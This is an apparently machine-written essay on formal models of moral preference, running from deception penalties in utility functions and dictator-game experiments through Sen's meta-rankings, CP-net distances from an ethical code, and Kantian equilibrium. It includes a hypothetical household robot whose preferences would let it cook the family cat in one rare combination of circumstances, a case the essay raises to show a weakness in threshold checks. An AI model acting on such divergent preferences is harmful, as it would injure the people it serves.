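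If d is infinite, no gain can outweigh a deception, but any chance of deceiving someone, however small, rules an option out. An infinite w is even less appealing, because the seller's own interests then count for nothing beside the buyer's and she should give him the car. Capping how much her own gain can count at a level below d would rule out options that are certain to deceive but, like Lee-Stronach's ceilings, would still allow a high risk of deception.

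Adding terms also assumes that changing one leaves the others the same, which may not be true of people's moral motives. Capraro and colleagues cite evidence that paying blood donors reduces donations, and that offering people money makes them less willing to accept a nuclear-waste site nearby. They describe a model, by the economists Brekke, Kverndokk and Nyborg, in which a fee for not contributing to a public good can lead people to think they have no moral duty to contribute. Something similar could happen to the seller with a d of 1,800. If the terms simply add, a fine of 500 for hiding faults raises her total cost to 2,300. But if she comes to regard the fine as the price of keeping quiet, d falls to 0 and the total to 500, so the fine makes her dishonest.

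### Whether generous people are consistent

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked whether a well-behaved preference ordering can express people's concern for others. They used the dictator game, in which one person divides money with another who has no say, and varied the price of giving. At a price of 0.25, the recipient got four tokens for each one the dictator gave up, and at a price of 3, the dictator had to give up three tokens for the recipient to get one.

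The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) tests whether a person's choices are consistent. Roughly, a person fails it if her choices imply, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that she likes one division at least as much as another, yet she picks the second when she could have had the first with money left over. Andreoni and Miller report in their abstract that over 98% of subjects made consistent choices. Eckel (2021), reviewing the paper in a chapter with the same title, writes that people's gifts respond to price and endowment much as their purchases do.

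The subjects agreed much less about what to maximize. According to Capraro and colleagues, 22.7% were perfectly selfish, 14.2% equalized the payoffs, and 6.2% behaved like utilitarians, giving only when the recipient gained more than they lost. For the other 57%, Andreoni and Miller fitted the function

u = (a·x₁^ρ + (1 − a)·x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where x₁ is the dictator's money, x₂ is the recipient's, a is the importance of her own share, and a lower ρ means that she cares more about keeping the two amounts close. They found three types. The last two columns show how much of her tokens each type would give up at two prices, calculated from the fitted numbers.

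| Type | a | ρ | Gives up at price 1 | Gives up at price 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly selfish | 0.758 | 0.621 | 5% | 32% |
| Weakly Rawlsian | 0.654 | −0.350 | 38% | 30% |
| Weakly utilitarian | 0.576 | 0.669 | 28% | 87% |

When giving is cheap, the weakly Rawlsian type, named after John Rawls's concern for the worst off, gives up less because a smaller sacrifice keeps the payoffs close. The weakly utilitarian type gives up far more because each token given up does more good. A single weight w cannot describe either type, because it implies giving everything when w is above the price of giving and nothing when w is below it.

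Both the selfish and the unselfish subjects in the experiment were consistent. This shows that unselfish people need not be irrational, but it gives no reason to favor one type over another.

### Whether people care about the act itself

In 2005, the economist Uri Gneezy studied lying with a sender-receiver game. Only the sender knows how much money each player would get from each of two options. She sends the receiver a message saying which option is better for him, and he chooses one. Many senders told the truth even though lying would have earned them more. People behaved differently when they could choose between the same payoffs directly, without having to lie.

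*Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) describes a stricter test, using versions of the game in which a white lie would benefit both players equally. Neither altruism nor a dislike of inequality gives the sender a reason to tell the truth, yet a significant proportion of senders told it. In terms of the seller's utility, their d is greater than (1 + w) times the gain from lying.

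The available options also matter. In an experiment by the economist John List, dictators had $10, recipients had $5, and about 70% of dictators gave something when they could give up to $5. When they could also take $1 from the recipient, the most common choice was to give nothing, though only 20% took the dollar. Some dictators must therefore have preferred giving to keeping everything only when they couldn't take, even though the payoffs from giving and keeping were the same in both games. Keeping everything may look decent rather than mean when stealing is possible.

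Capraro and Rand (2018), in *Do the Right Thing*, tested whether people who behave generously care about equality, the total payoff, or doing what seems right. They designed a trade-off game in which one person chooses between two divisions of money among three people. The equal division gives each person 13 cents, while the efficient one gives the chooser 15 and the other two 23 and 13. The experimenters labelled the equal choice "being nice" for some subjects and the efficient choice "being nice" for others.

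In the first of six studies, 498 Americans recruited online played this game and a prisoner's dilemma. When the equal division was labeled "nice", 47.2% chose it, compared with 5.6% when the efficient division had that label. The label also changed which people cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. When the equal division was labeled nice, 49.1% of those who chose it cooperated, compared with 22.7% of the rest. When the efficient division was labeled nice, 36.3% of those who chose it cooperated, compared with 14.5% of the rest, but the rest were only about 14 people and the difference was not statistically significant.

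The second study found the same reversal in a dictator game, where subjects' expectations about the other player could not affect their choices. If generous people preferred equality or efficiency for its own sake, they would have chosen the same division under either label. Capraro and Rand concluded that people have a general preference for doing what they think is right. In another study, they asked people which choice was morally right. 76.8% said the equal division when it was labeled nice, and 86.4% said the efficient one when that was labeled nice. Showing subjects that four out of five earlier players had chosen a particular division had much less effect than the label.

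In *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice*, Tappin and Capraro (2018) point out two weaknesses in this design. The efficient division paid the chooser 2 cents more, so some people may have chosen it out of self-interest. The nice option was also always the one that changed the starting amounts. In their preregistered test, the chooser got 13 cents either way and there were no starting amounts. They labeled only one option, using phrases such as "be fair" or "be ungenerous". Among 784 participants, 69% chose the efficient division when the wording favored it, and 40% did when the wording favored equality. Negative labels worked about as well as positive ones.

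The table shows how much of their 10 cents people gave away in the dictator game, depending on whether they followed the label in the trade-off game.

| Experiment | Wording favored | Followed it | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capraro and Rand, second study | Equality | 40.1% | 18.7% |
| Capraro and Rand, second study | Efficiency | 30.0% | 17.2% |
| Tappin and Capraro | Equality | 34.0% | 23.8% |
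| Tappin and Capraro | Efficiency | 31.9% | 25.3% |

The pattern held, but the differences in giving were about half as large. Capraro and Rand deliberately used the labels to hint at what was appropriate, so a wish to please the experimenters might also explain why the same people followed the hint and gave generously. And with only a few cents at stake, the experiments cannot show how much people would pay to do the right thing.

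Capraro and colleagues conclude that payoffs alone explain giving in the dictator game, the rejection of unfair offers and cooperation in one-shot games, but not costly truth-telling or the effects of extra options and of wording. Adding a moral term to the utility function can account for all of these findings. In the version by the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber, a person's utility from an act is v(money) + γN, where N is how socially appropriate the act is and γ is how much she cares about that. Capraro and Perc replace N with how right she herself thinks the act is. The two can differ, as when a vegan thinks it is wrong to buy a steak but believes that most people would approve of her buying one.

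A moral term like this has to be measured separately from the choices it is meant to explain, because otherwise it could fit almost any behavior. Krupka and Weber asked people to rate how appropriate each act was and paid them for matching the most common rating. Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov measured how much people care about following rules for their own sake. Their subjects walked a figure past five red traffic lights and lost money for every second they waited. Those who waited longer also gave more in the dictator game.

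Even a well-measured term describes what people think is right, which a change of wording can alter. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) reports an experiment in which recipients in a dictator game could choose the instructions the dictator would read. A significant proportion chose wording that was likely to get them more money. If the seller's d depends on whether she calls her silence "lying" or "selling as seen", she can lower it by choosing her words. A designer should therefore make d depend on features of the act that stay the same whatever it is called, such as whether the buyer ends up with a false belief that the seller could have corrected.

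### Whether every moral theory fits this form

Subtracting d treats the deception as part of the outcome, so a sale involving fraud counts as a worse result. Some philosophers think nearly every moral theory can be rewritten this way, as an instruction to bring about the best outcome. This rewriting is called consequentializing. In *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007), Douglas Portmore described how to do it by taking whatever the theory counts for or against an act and counting it for or against the outcome that includes the act.

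Side constraints make the recipe harder to follow. If all deceptions are equally bad, the seller should deceive one buyer to stop her rival from deceiving five, but a side constraint forbids this. Her ranking must therefore be relative to her and treat one deception by her as worse than five by him, while his ranking treats his own deceptions as worst. James Dreier defended such rankings in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993). They must also be relative to time, to cover trade-offs between her present and future lies.

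Portmore wanted to keep two attractive ideas. The first is that it can't be wrong to bring about the best available outcome, and the second is that ordinary moral judgments about promises and killing are mostly correct. Mark Schroeder objected in 2007 that the first idea is appealing because of the ordinary meaning of "best", which isn't relative to anyone. The objection seems right to me, but it matters less to a designer, who needs a ranking that produces the right choices, whatever that ranking is called.

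Campbell Brown argued in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that the recipe does not work for some theories. He held that a consequentialist theory must give everyone the same ranking, which excludes Dreier's version. It must also always permit at least one option, and its verdicts on different sets of options must fit together as choices from a single ranking would. A theory that allows for genuine dilemmas fails the second condition. A finite list of ranked options always has a best one, so a theory on which all the seller's options are wrong cannot be one that requires her to choose the best.

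Horton's case of the collapsing building shows how a theory can fail the third. A bystander would lose his arms by saving either one child or two. If he can save only one or none, either choice is permissible, so the two must rank equally. If he can also save both children, saving none and saving both are permissible, so these must rank equally too. Saving one then ranks equally with saving both, and should be permissible whenever saving both is. But the usual verdict is that he may not save only one when he could save both, so no single complete and transitive ranking of the three options fits.

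A defender can describe the options more finely, as with Erna's last apple, and distinguish "saving one child" from "saving one child when he could have saved both". The ranking then works. But if every outcome includes the menu it came from, a ranking can reproduce any pattern of verdicts that permits at least one option from each menu, which makes it as uninformative as Sen's separate ordering for each menu.

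### Keeping the reasons

In *What Matters and How It Matters* (2017), Franz Dietrich and Christian List proposed a representation that keeps more information. It lists which properties of the options matter in a given situation and ranks sets of these properties. An option is permissible if its relevant properties rank at least as high as those of every alternative. The properties can involve the menu, so Erna's theory can explicitly include "is the last piece of fruit", and anyone can ask whether that should matter.

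Suppose one theory forbids deceiving the buyer and another forbids leaving him worse off than before the sale. In the car sale, both exclude concealment and permit the other two options. Dietrich and List's representation still distinguishes the theories, because the relevant property is deception in the first and loss in the second. If the seller hides the fault but charges only 3,400, the buyer gains 100, so the second theory permits the sale and the first does not. A designer who had kept only the ranking of the original three options would have no basis for deciding this case.

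Two theories can even give the same verdict in every possible case for different reasons. One person may think that deception is wrong because of what it does to the person deceived, and another that it is wrong because God forbids it. If God forbids exactly the acts that the first person objects to, no choice will distinguish their theories. Dietrich and List take such cases to show that a theory's verdicts are not enough to identify it.

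This last kind of difference may not matter for a machine that only has to choose correctly, but it can matter a good deal to the people the machine deals with. The seller with a w of 0.25 and a d of 1,800 is honest with the buyer at 5,000 but would have cheated him at 5,500, though he may think she was honest because he was relying on her word.

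## Ranking preference orderings and measuring their distance from a moral code

Rules exclude some of an agent's options, and moral weights change how much she values them. In *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, Sen (1974) proposed that people can also judge whole preference orderings morally. Someone who enjoys meat may still think it would be better to have a vegetarian's preferences. A ranking of preference orderings is called a meta-ranking. Sen returned to the idea in *Rational Fools* three years later.

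### Three ways to rank the same outcomes

Sen's main illustration was the prisoner's dilemma. He compared three orderings that a player might have over its four outcomes.

| | Self-interested | Assurance | Other-regarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | She defects, he cooperates | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Second | Both cooperate | She defects, he cooperates | She cooperates, he defects |
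| Third | Both defect | Both defect | She defects, he cooperates |
| Worst | She cooperates, he defects | She cooperates, he defects | Both defect |

A player who follows the self-interested ordering defects whatever the other player does. With the assurance ordering, she makes the same choice she expects him to make. With the other-regarding ordering, she always cooperates.

Suppose both players really have the self-interested ordering. If they follow it, they get 1 each. If both act as if they had the other-regarding ordering, they cooperate and get 3 each. The same happens if both act as if they had the assurance ordering and each is confident that the other will cooperate. Their actual preferences have not changed, and by those preferences each is better off with 3 than with 1.

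Two players who follow the assurance ordering need confidence in each other, because they can still end up with 1 each if they distrust one another. A player who follows the other-regarding ordering doesn't need this confidence, but gets 0 against someone who defects.

Some people actually have these preference orderings. A player who dislikes being ahead, with a β between 1/4 and 3/4 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, ranks the outcomes exactly as in the assurance column. An altruist who gives the other player's payoff a weight above 1/3 always cooperates, although her ranking matches the last column only if the weight is between 1 and 3. Sen argues that players who don't have these preferences can still act on the orderings.

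Sen ranked the other-regarding ordering as morally best, the assurance ordering second and the self-interested ordering last. From this ranking, a player who is unwilling to cooperate with a defector can still see that it is better to be a reliable partner than to exploit one. If she knew only which ordering was best, she would not know how to choose between the other two.

When people act as if they had different preferences, economists cannot easily infer their real preferences from their choices. An observer who sees a player cooperate cannot tell which preference ordering is really the player's. In *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, Silva-Leander (2024) looks for versions of the usual axiom about choices and preferences that are consistent with Sen's critique and apply even to people who do not consistently maximize utility.

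### Wanting to have other preferences

Two American philosophers published related ideas at about the same time. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Frankfurt thought that caring which of one's desires leads to action is part of being a person, and he used the word "wanton" for a creature that doesn't care.

Richard Jeffrey brought the idea into decision theory in "Preference among Preferences" (1974). He treated having a preference as one more thing that a person can have preferences about. Let S stand for smoking and A for abstaining. A reluctant smoker has the preferences

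S ≻ A and (A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A).

A smoker would rather smoke than abstain, but would also rather be someone who preferred abstaining. These preferences are consistent because the first is between two actions and the second is between two states of her own mind.

Frankfurt and Jeffrey were concerned with what a person wants to want. A moral meta-ranking instead ranks preference orderings by how morally good it is to act on them, whether or not the person wants to have them. The car seller may accept that her ordering, which puts concealment first, ranks low morally and still not want to change it, because it makes her money. A gang member may wish he were more ruthless, and this higher-order preference is morally worse than the preference he wants to lose.

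Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that second-order desires are just more desires, so it is unclear why they should have special authority. The objection is less of a threat to a moral meta-ranking, whose authority comes from moral reasons rather than from being one of the agent's desires. But those reasons need the same defense as the reasons behind any moral ranking of the options.

### Baier's objection

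Baier (1977) rejected the proposal in *Rationality and morality*. According to the paper's abstract, which PhilArchive lists under Sen's reply, he argued that varying people's preferences does not remove the clash between individual rationality and what is best for the individual or for society. He also argued that Sen's moral ordering of preferences does not resolve the dilemma's conflict between individual and social good, and creates a new one between rationality and the individual's good.

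The game illustrates both complaints. If the two players acquire assurance preferences, they can cooperate happily, but they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Players who keep their self-interested preferences still face the dilemma. If a player keeps those preferences but acts as if she were other-regarding, she loses 1 whatever the other player does. So if acting this way is rational, being rational makes her worse off.

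Sen (1977) replied in the same volume of *Erkenntnis* with *Rationality and morality*. His original proposal already addresses the first complaint, because the players only have to act as if they had other preferences. They remain in the dilemma, and going from 1 to 3 is a gain by their own standards.

The second complaint is harder to answer, because the loss of 1 is real. Baier could hardly object to the loss itself, since he too ranked moral considerations above self-interested ones. His objection is better understood as a demand for an account of rationality on which accepting the loss is reasonable. The last part of his paper sketches accounts of rationality and morality meant to avoid both problems.

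This demand seems fair. Each player has a reason to want both of them to act on the other-regarding ordering, because 3 is better than 1. But this doesn't give her a reason to act on it herself, since her move does not change his. Baier's argument for moral rules has the same gap.

Aristotle's account of character helps to distinguish accepting a meta-ranking from being motivated to follow it. He distinguished a temperate person, who has no bad desires to resist, from a self-controlled one, who resists them, and a weak-willed one, who knows better but gives in. Sellers of all three kinds can accept the same meta-ranking. The temperate seller already prefers disclosure. The self-controlled one would like the 5,000 but discloses out of commitment, and the weak-willed one conceals the fault and regrets it. They differ in upbringing, habit and strength of will, which a ranking cannot supply.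 The meta-ranking would also have no effect on Hume's sensible knave, who could recite it correctly while hiding the fault.

A machine's designer can supply the missing motive by programming the machine to act on the higher-ranked ordering, but still has to compare the orderings.

### A moral code as a CP-net

In *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, Loreggia and colleagues suggested ranking preference orderings by their distance from a moral code, which a designer would write as a reference ordering. The closer an ordering was to the reference, the higher it would rank. The designer can't simply list the options in order, because their number doubles with every yes-or-no feature. Twenty features give more than a million options.

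They therefore proposed using CP-nets (conditional preference networks). *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "I prefer red wine to white wine if meat is served", which compares two meals with meat that differ only in the wine. A CP-net consists of statements like this for each feature and a record of which features the preferences depend on.

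Suppose that the car sale has two features. The seller discloses or conceals the fault, and she charges a high price, meaning the most the buyer would agree to given what he knows, or a low one. A moral code could then contain three statements:

- Disclosing is better than concealing.
- If the buyer knows about the fault, a high price is better than a low one.
- If he does not know, a low price is better than a high one.

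The second statement allows honest sellers to make a living, and the third limits the buyer's loss. The third is also what philosophers of law call a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies to someone who has already broken a duty. Loreggia, Calegari and colleagues (2022), in *How to model contrary-to-duty with GCP-nets*, represent such obligations with a related kind of preference network. These obligations, like the second place in Sen's meta-ranking, guide people who are not going to do what is best.

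To get from the statements to an ordering, one changes a single feature at a time from a better value to a worse one. This is called a worsening flip. Starting from disclosure at a high price, the seller can lower the price, then conceal the fault, then raise the price, and each flip makes things worse. An option ranks above every option that a chain of such flips can reach, so the moral order is:

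disclose-high ≻ disclose-low ≻ conceal-low ≻ conceal-high.

If no feature depends on itself through a chain of other features, the best option is easy to find by going through the features in order and taking the best value for each. Deciding which of two given options is better can take far longer. Loreggia and colleagues see this as a danger for a machine that has to choose quickly between two terrible options.

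A dishonest seller's CP-net might contain two statements, that concealing is better than disclosing and that a high price is better than a low one. These statements leave conceal-low and disclose-high unranked, because each option is better in one feature. If she decides about disclosure first and then about price, her complete ordering is conceal-high, conceal-low, disclose-high, disclose-low.

The seller and the code have separate CP-nets even though both use the same features. Rossi and Loreggia (2019), in *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, give two reasons for keeping them separate. A designer can choose how to combine preferences and ethics, and different people can provide them. For example, the seller could state what she wants, and a trade association could write the code.

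### Counting inversions

The usual measure of distance between two orderings is the Kendall tau distance, which counts inversions, the pairs of options that the two orderings rank in opposite ways. Dividing this count by the total number of pairs, which is six for four options, gives a figure between 0 and 1. The table compares the moral order with the dishonest seller's ordering and with that of an honest seller, who puts disclosure first and then a high price.

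| Morally better option | Morally worse option | Dishonest seller | Honest seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose-high | Disclose-low | Agrees | Agrees |
| Disclose-high | Conceal-low | Inverts | Agrees |
| Disclose-high | Conceal-high | Inverts | Agrees |
| Disclose-low | Conceal-low | Inverts | Agrees |
| Disclose-low | Conceal-high | Inverts | Agrees |
| Conceal-low | Conceal-high | Inverts | Inverts |

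The dishonest seller's preferences reverse the moral code's ranking on 5 of the 6 pairs, a distance of 0.83. The honest seller's preferences reverse it on 1 pair, a distance of 0.17, and that pair concerns how much she would charge if she were cheating.

These figures treat both sellers' orderings as complete. For incomplete orderings, Loreggia and colleagues add a penalty p, at least 0.5 and less than 1, for each pair that only one of the two orderings ranks. If p were below 0.5, the direct distance between two orderings could be longer than the total distance through a third, so the measure would not be a proper distance. Each seller's two statements leave one pair unranked, so with p = 0.5 the distances are (4 + 0.5)/6 = 0.75 and (1 + 0.5)/6 = 0.25.

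The exact count quickly becomes impractical as features are added, since just nine yes-or-no features give 512 options and 130,816 pairs. Loreggia and colleagues show that, in general, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide even whether the distance between two CP-nets is zero, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They leave open whether the problem is equally hard when both CP-nets allow the same order of features.

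They therefore developed two approximations that work directly from the CP-nets' statements. The first requires the two CP-nets to share an order of features. With m yes-or-no features, each differing statement contributes

2^(f + m − 1 − k)

inversions, where f is the number of features that come after the one in question and k is the number of features it depends on. The sum is then divided by the number of pairs, 2^(m−1)(2^m − 1). In the car sale, m = 2 and there are 6 pairs. The dishonest seller's statement about disclosure differs from the code's and contributes 2^(1 + 1 − 0) = 4. Her preference for a high price agrees with the code if she discloses the fault and differs if she conceals it, which contributes 2^(0 + 1 − 1) = 1. The total is 5, the same as in the table.

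The second approximation drops the requirement of a shared order. Loreggia and colleagues lacked real data, so they tested both approximations on 1,000 randomly generated CP-nets for each number of features from two to nine. With nine features, computing the exact distance between two CP-nets took about 33 seconds, while either approximation took 0.027 seconds. The first approximation differed from the exact distance on which of two CP-nets was closer to a third in about 9% of cases, and the second in about 13%.

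They report that the average error never exceeded 10%. This figure may understate the inaccuracy, because their formula keeps the sign of each error, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. In the car sale, the first approximation overestimates the dishonest seller's distance (0.83 instead of 0.75) and underestimates the honest seller's (0.17 instead of 0.25).

Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *CPMetric*, trained a neural network to estimate the distance instead. With seven features, the network's average error was about 0.025, compared with 0.037 for the second approximation. It compared three CP-nets in 0.14 milliseconds, while the approximation took 4.65. In most of the training pairs, the two CP-nets were a moderate distance apart, because randomly generated CP-nets are rarely almost identical or almost opposite. That could matter in ethical uses, where the designer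 mainly needs to recognize orderings that are close to the code.

### Two thresholds

Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, describe a procedure that uses the distance to decide how much freedom an agent's preferences should have:

1. Write the agent's preferences as one CP-net and the ethical priorities as another.
2. Compute the distance between them.
3. If the distance is within a first threshold, let the agent choose by her own preferences.
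4. Otherwise, go down her ordering from the top until an option is close enough to what the ethical CP-net recommends. A second threshold determines what counts as close enough.

Suppose the first threshold is 0.3. The honest seller is at 0.17, so she takes her favorite option, disclosure at a high price. The dishonest seller is at 0.83, so the procedure searches her ordering for a compromise.

The search needs a way to measure the distance between two options. One way is to count how many places an option lies below the best one in the moral order, and to rule out any option more than one place down. The seller's first choice, conceal-high, is three places down, and her second, conceal-low, is two. Her third choice, disclose-high, is the morally best option, so she has to sell the car honestly.

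One can also count the features in which an option differs from the morally best one. Conceal-high differs from disclose-high only in disclosure. If the second threshold allows one difference, the search ends at the seller's first choice, and she may cheat the buyer. If it allows none, only disclose-high is left and her preferences have no influence. The buyer's protection therefore depends heavily on a seemingly technical choice.

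A rule against deception would have stopped the dishonest seller without any distances or thresholds. The procedure is more useful when a code consists of many small recommendations and breaking any one of them is not serious enough to ban, as with a doctor's advice about diet. A patient whose tastes are roughly healthy can eat what she likes, while one with less healthy tastes gets a meal close to the advice.

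How much people give up under such a procedure is partly an empirical question. Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable (2018), in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, report an experiment in which following ethical principles did not significantly reduce the quality of decisions, judged by the person's own preferences. This is encouraging for everyday use, but the average loss may be small even if losses are large in cases where preferences and ethics conflict, such as that of the dishonest seller, who gives up 2,000 of her 5,000.

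### What a count of inversions leaves out

In Sen's own example, the distance gives the right ranking. If the other-regarding ordering is the moral code, the assurance ordering inverts 2 of the 6 pairs and the self-interested one inverts 3, so their distances are 0.33 and 0.5. But in the game of chicken, a player most prefers to defect while the other cooperates, followed by mutual cooperation, then cooperating alone, and finally mutual defection. This ordering also inverts 2 pairs, so it is as close to the code as the assurance ordering, even though the chicken player defects when she expects the other to cooperate and the assurance player cooperates.

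The count also gives serious and trivial wrongs the same weight. Suppose a dealer's code ranks only disclosing a fault above concealing it, and washing a car before the sale above leaving it dirty. One dealer conceals faults but likes clean cars, and another discloses faults but prefers not to wash the cars. Each inverts two pairs and, with p = 0.5, gets half a penalty for each of two more, so both are at an exact distance of 3/6 = 0.5 from the code.

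The problem lies partly in the code itself, because its two statements do not rank an honest sale of a dirty car against a dishonest sale of a clean one, which differ in both features. Loreggia and colleagues acknowledge that CP-nets cannot represent every ordering, so a designer may have to approximate the true ethical ordering. The approximation in this example omits the fact that honesty matters more than washing the car.

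The first of the two approximate distances fills this gap by using the order of the features. If disclosure comes first, the dishonest dealer's distance is 0.67 and that of the dealer with dirty cars is 0.33. If washing comes first, the figures swap and the dishonest dealer appears more moral. Loreggia and colleagues point out that a difference in the first feature alone always produces a distance of at least one half. The order of the features therefore works as a set of moral weights, and a designer could easily choose it for convenience without noticing that it has this effect.

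Explicit weights would be better. If every pair that differs in honesty counts ten times as much as one that differs only in washing, the exact distances become 0.71 for the dishonest dealer and 0.29 for the other dealer. Somebody still has to choose the factor of ten, just as somebody has to choose the penalty for deception in the seller's utility, but people can at least see the factor and argue about it.

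Another problem, which weights do not solve, is that the distance averages over circumstances. Suppose seven yes-or-no features describe each dinner that a household robot could make, and the last is whether it cooks the family's cat. The other six can combine in 64 ways. The robot's preferences match the code except in one combination, in which the fridge is empty, the shops are shut and so on, and the robot ranks cooking the cat above not cooking it. By the first approximation, the robot inverts 1 pair out of 8,128, a distance of about 0.0001. Any threshold that tolerates ordinary differences in taste would let the robot follow its own preferences, even in that combination. If the designer counted only the 64 pairs that differ only in whether the cat is cooked, the distance would still be just 1/64, or 0.016.

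The procedure would be safer if the designer always checked the chosen option, however close the two orderings were. The check would not hinder the honest seller, whose first choice passes at once. It would also catch the robot, provided that cooking the cat counts as a large departure under the measure of distance between options. Comparing whole orderings would then no longer determine what the agent may do, but it could still be used to track changes over time, another purpose Loreggia and colleagues had in mind. If the seller's distance from the code fell from 0.83 to 0.17 after she joined a trade association, her preferences would have moved toward the code, which would be an improvement if the code is a good one.

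Later research has changed what the distance covers and how one might obtain it. Alkhiri and Mouhoub (2022), in *Constrained CP-nets Similarity*, study CP-nets with constraints on the options. Constraints matter for ethics because a seller's preferences among options she could never choose should not affect how moral she looks.

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) study distances between opinions that people express in their own words. Standard methods represent each text as a point in space and place texts with similar meanings close together. These distances can mislead because "I would tell the buyer about the fault" and "I would not tell the buyer about the fault" share most of their words, but few people would agree with both. Blair and colleagues argue that a person should be closer to statements she agrees with. A designer could similarly measure distance from a moral code by fitting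 the weight of each inversion to people's judgments of how serious it is. The resulting distance would reflect any prejudice in those judgments, as other rankings learned from people do.

Some moral considerations may not fit on a common scale. *Ethics2vec* gives the example of a medical agent that must weigh a patient's life against the cost of treatment. It calls such values incommensurable but also holds that aligning human and artificial values requires a common space with a metric. That requirement seems too strong, since a machine can obey a ban on deception without measuring how far deception is from anything else. The machine does need a metric once it has to make trade-offs, and that metric then contains an exchange rate between life and money, whether or not anyone chose it.

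Rossi and Mattei ask who should decide the ethical boundary, given that cultures disagree about what is ethical and their views change over time. If the seller sets her own thresholds, she can make them loose enough to allow concealment. If the trade association sets them, it decides how far she may depart from its code, and buyers might reasonably want a say too.

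## Choosing as if everyone would choose the same way

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player would like both of them to cooperate, but her own move does not change the other's. Rules, moral weights and meta-rankings deal with this by changing what she may choose or which preferences she acts on. The economist John Roemer leaves her preferences unchanged but has her ask which move she would most like them both to make, rather than which is best for her given what the other player does.

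### Kantian equilibrium

Economists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only her own action. Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, calls this way of choosing autarchic, because each player treats everyone else's actions as fixed. His alternative is easiest to state for symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs. Let V(x, y) be a player's payoff when she does x and the other player does y. An action E* is a simple Kantian equilibrium if

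V(E*, E*) ≥ V(E, E) for every available action E.

In the prisoner's dilemma, V is 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so Kantian players cooperate. They need not care about each other, because each prefers 3 to 1 for herself. Roemer compares them to two people who build a house together because both want to live in it and neither could build it alone. He finds it easier to explain large-scale cooperation this way than by assuming that people care about strangers.

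The best common plan sometimes includes defecting. If a lone defector got 7 instead of 4, each player would do best if both cooperated with probability 5/6. Each would then average about 3.08, because an occasional 7 more than makes up for an occasional 0.

### Homo moralis

Roemer's players are entirely Kantian. In 2013, the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull described an agent who is only partly so, and called it *homo moralis*. Its utility is

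U(x, y) = (1 − k)·V(x, y) + k·V(x, x),

where k runs from 0 (selfish) to 1 (fully Kantian). The first term is what the agent actually gets, and the second is what she would get if the other player acted as she does. Researchers have since used the same formula to tune language models.

If the other player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 to *homo moralis* and defecting is worth 4(1 − k) + k = 4 − 3k. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 3k and defecting is worth 1. Either way, *homo moralis* cooperates when k is above 1/3. An altruist who gives the other player's payoff a weight of a also cooperates when a is above 1/3, so we cannot tell them apart by their choices in this game.

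A joint project can. It succeeds only if both people contribute.

| | Other contributes | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Do not contribute | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other person is not going to contribute, an altruist gets a utility of a by contributing and 1 + a by not contributing. She won't contribute, however large a is, because doing so would lower her own payoff by 1 and help nobody. *Homo moralis* compares 3k with 1 and contributes when k is above 1/3.

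Two altruists who expect each other not to contribute therefore get 1 each, while two people with a k above 1/3 get 3 each. But with a partner who really won't contribute, *homo moralis* wastes her contribution, and it is hard to see why that is more moral than keeping it.

*Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) extends the formula to larger groups by supposing that each of the others independently switches to the agent's strategy with probability k. A moderate k may then be too low to make the agent contribute. If a project needs all ten members of a group and nobody else is contributing, the agent contributes only if 3k⁹ is above 1, which requires a k above about 0.89.

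The seller and the buyer in the car sale have different roles, so one can first imagine, as Harsanyi's observer does, that everybody is equally likely to be in either role. The average gain is then 1,750 whether all sellers conceal faults or all disclose them. The Kantian term is therefore the same in both cases, and self-interest leads the seller to conceal the fault unless k is 1. In general, she conceals it when her gain from doing so exceeds k times the buyer's loss. An altruist who gives the buyer's loss a weight of k would decide the same way. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) analyzes a similar choice, and there too Kantian concern makes people less willing to take the selfish option.

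### Why such preferences might evolve

Alger and Weibull arrived at *homo moralis* by asking which preferences would survive if people with more successful preferences became more common. The answer depends on how often like meets like. Let r be the share of cooperators in a population that plays the prisoner's dilemma, and let σ measure assortativity. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability σ + (1 − σ)r, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − σ)r. Their average payoffs are:

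- Cooperators: 3σ + 3(1 − σ)r
- Defectors: 1 + 3(1 − σ)r

Cooperators do better when σ is above 1/3, however rare they are. *Homo moralis* also cooperates only when k is above 1/3. As Capraro and colleagues explain, Alger and Weibull proved more generally that evolution leads to a k equal to σ.

Constrained maximizers have to recognize each other, but people of the same type can also meet without doing so. Full siblings, for example, share a rare inherited trait about half the time, and neighbors may have learned their habits from the same people. If people meet at random, σ is 0 and so is k. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes this as a common conclusion in research on hidden preferences, but adds that institutions can also separate people by giving different types a reason to join different groups. Capraro and colleagues suggest that if markets match people less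 assortatively than business partnerships do, people should be less moral in markets.

Roemer went further and claimed that Kantians drive selfish players to extinction in games where players only need to coordinate. Laslier (2020) modeled the process explicitly in *Do Kantians drive others to extinction* and found that this does not always happen.

Even if the evolutionary argument is right, it explains why people might have these preferences without showing that they should. Roemer himself mentions the tribes of New Guinea, whose members cooperated closely with one another and fought other tribes. Matching like with like could favor both the cooperation and the fighting.

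### Team reasoning and rule utilitarianism

In team reasoning, associated with Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden, a player asks "What should we do?", finds the combination of actions that is best for the group, and does her part. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma reason this way, they cooperate.

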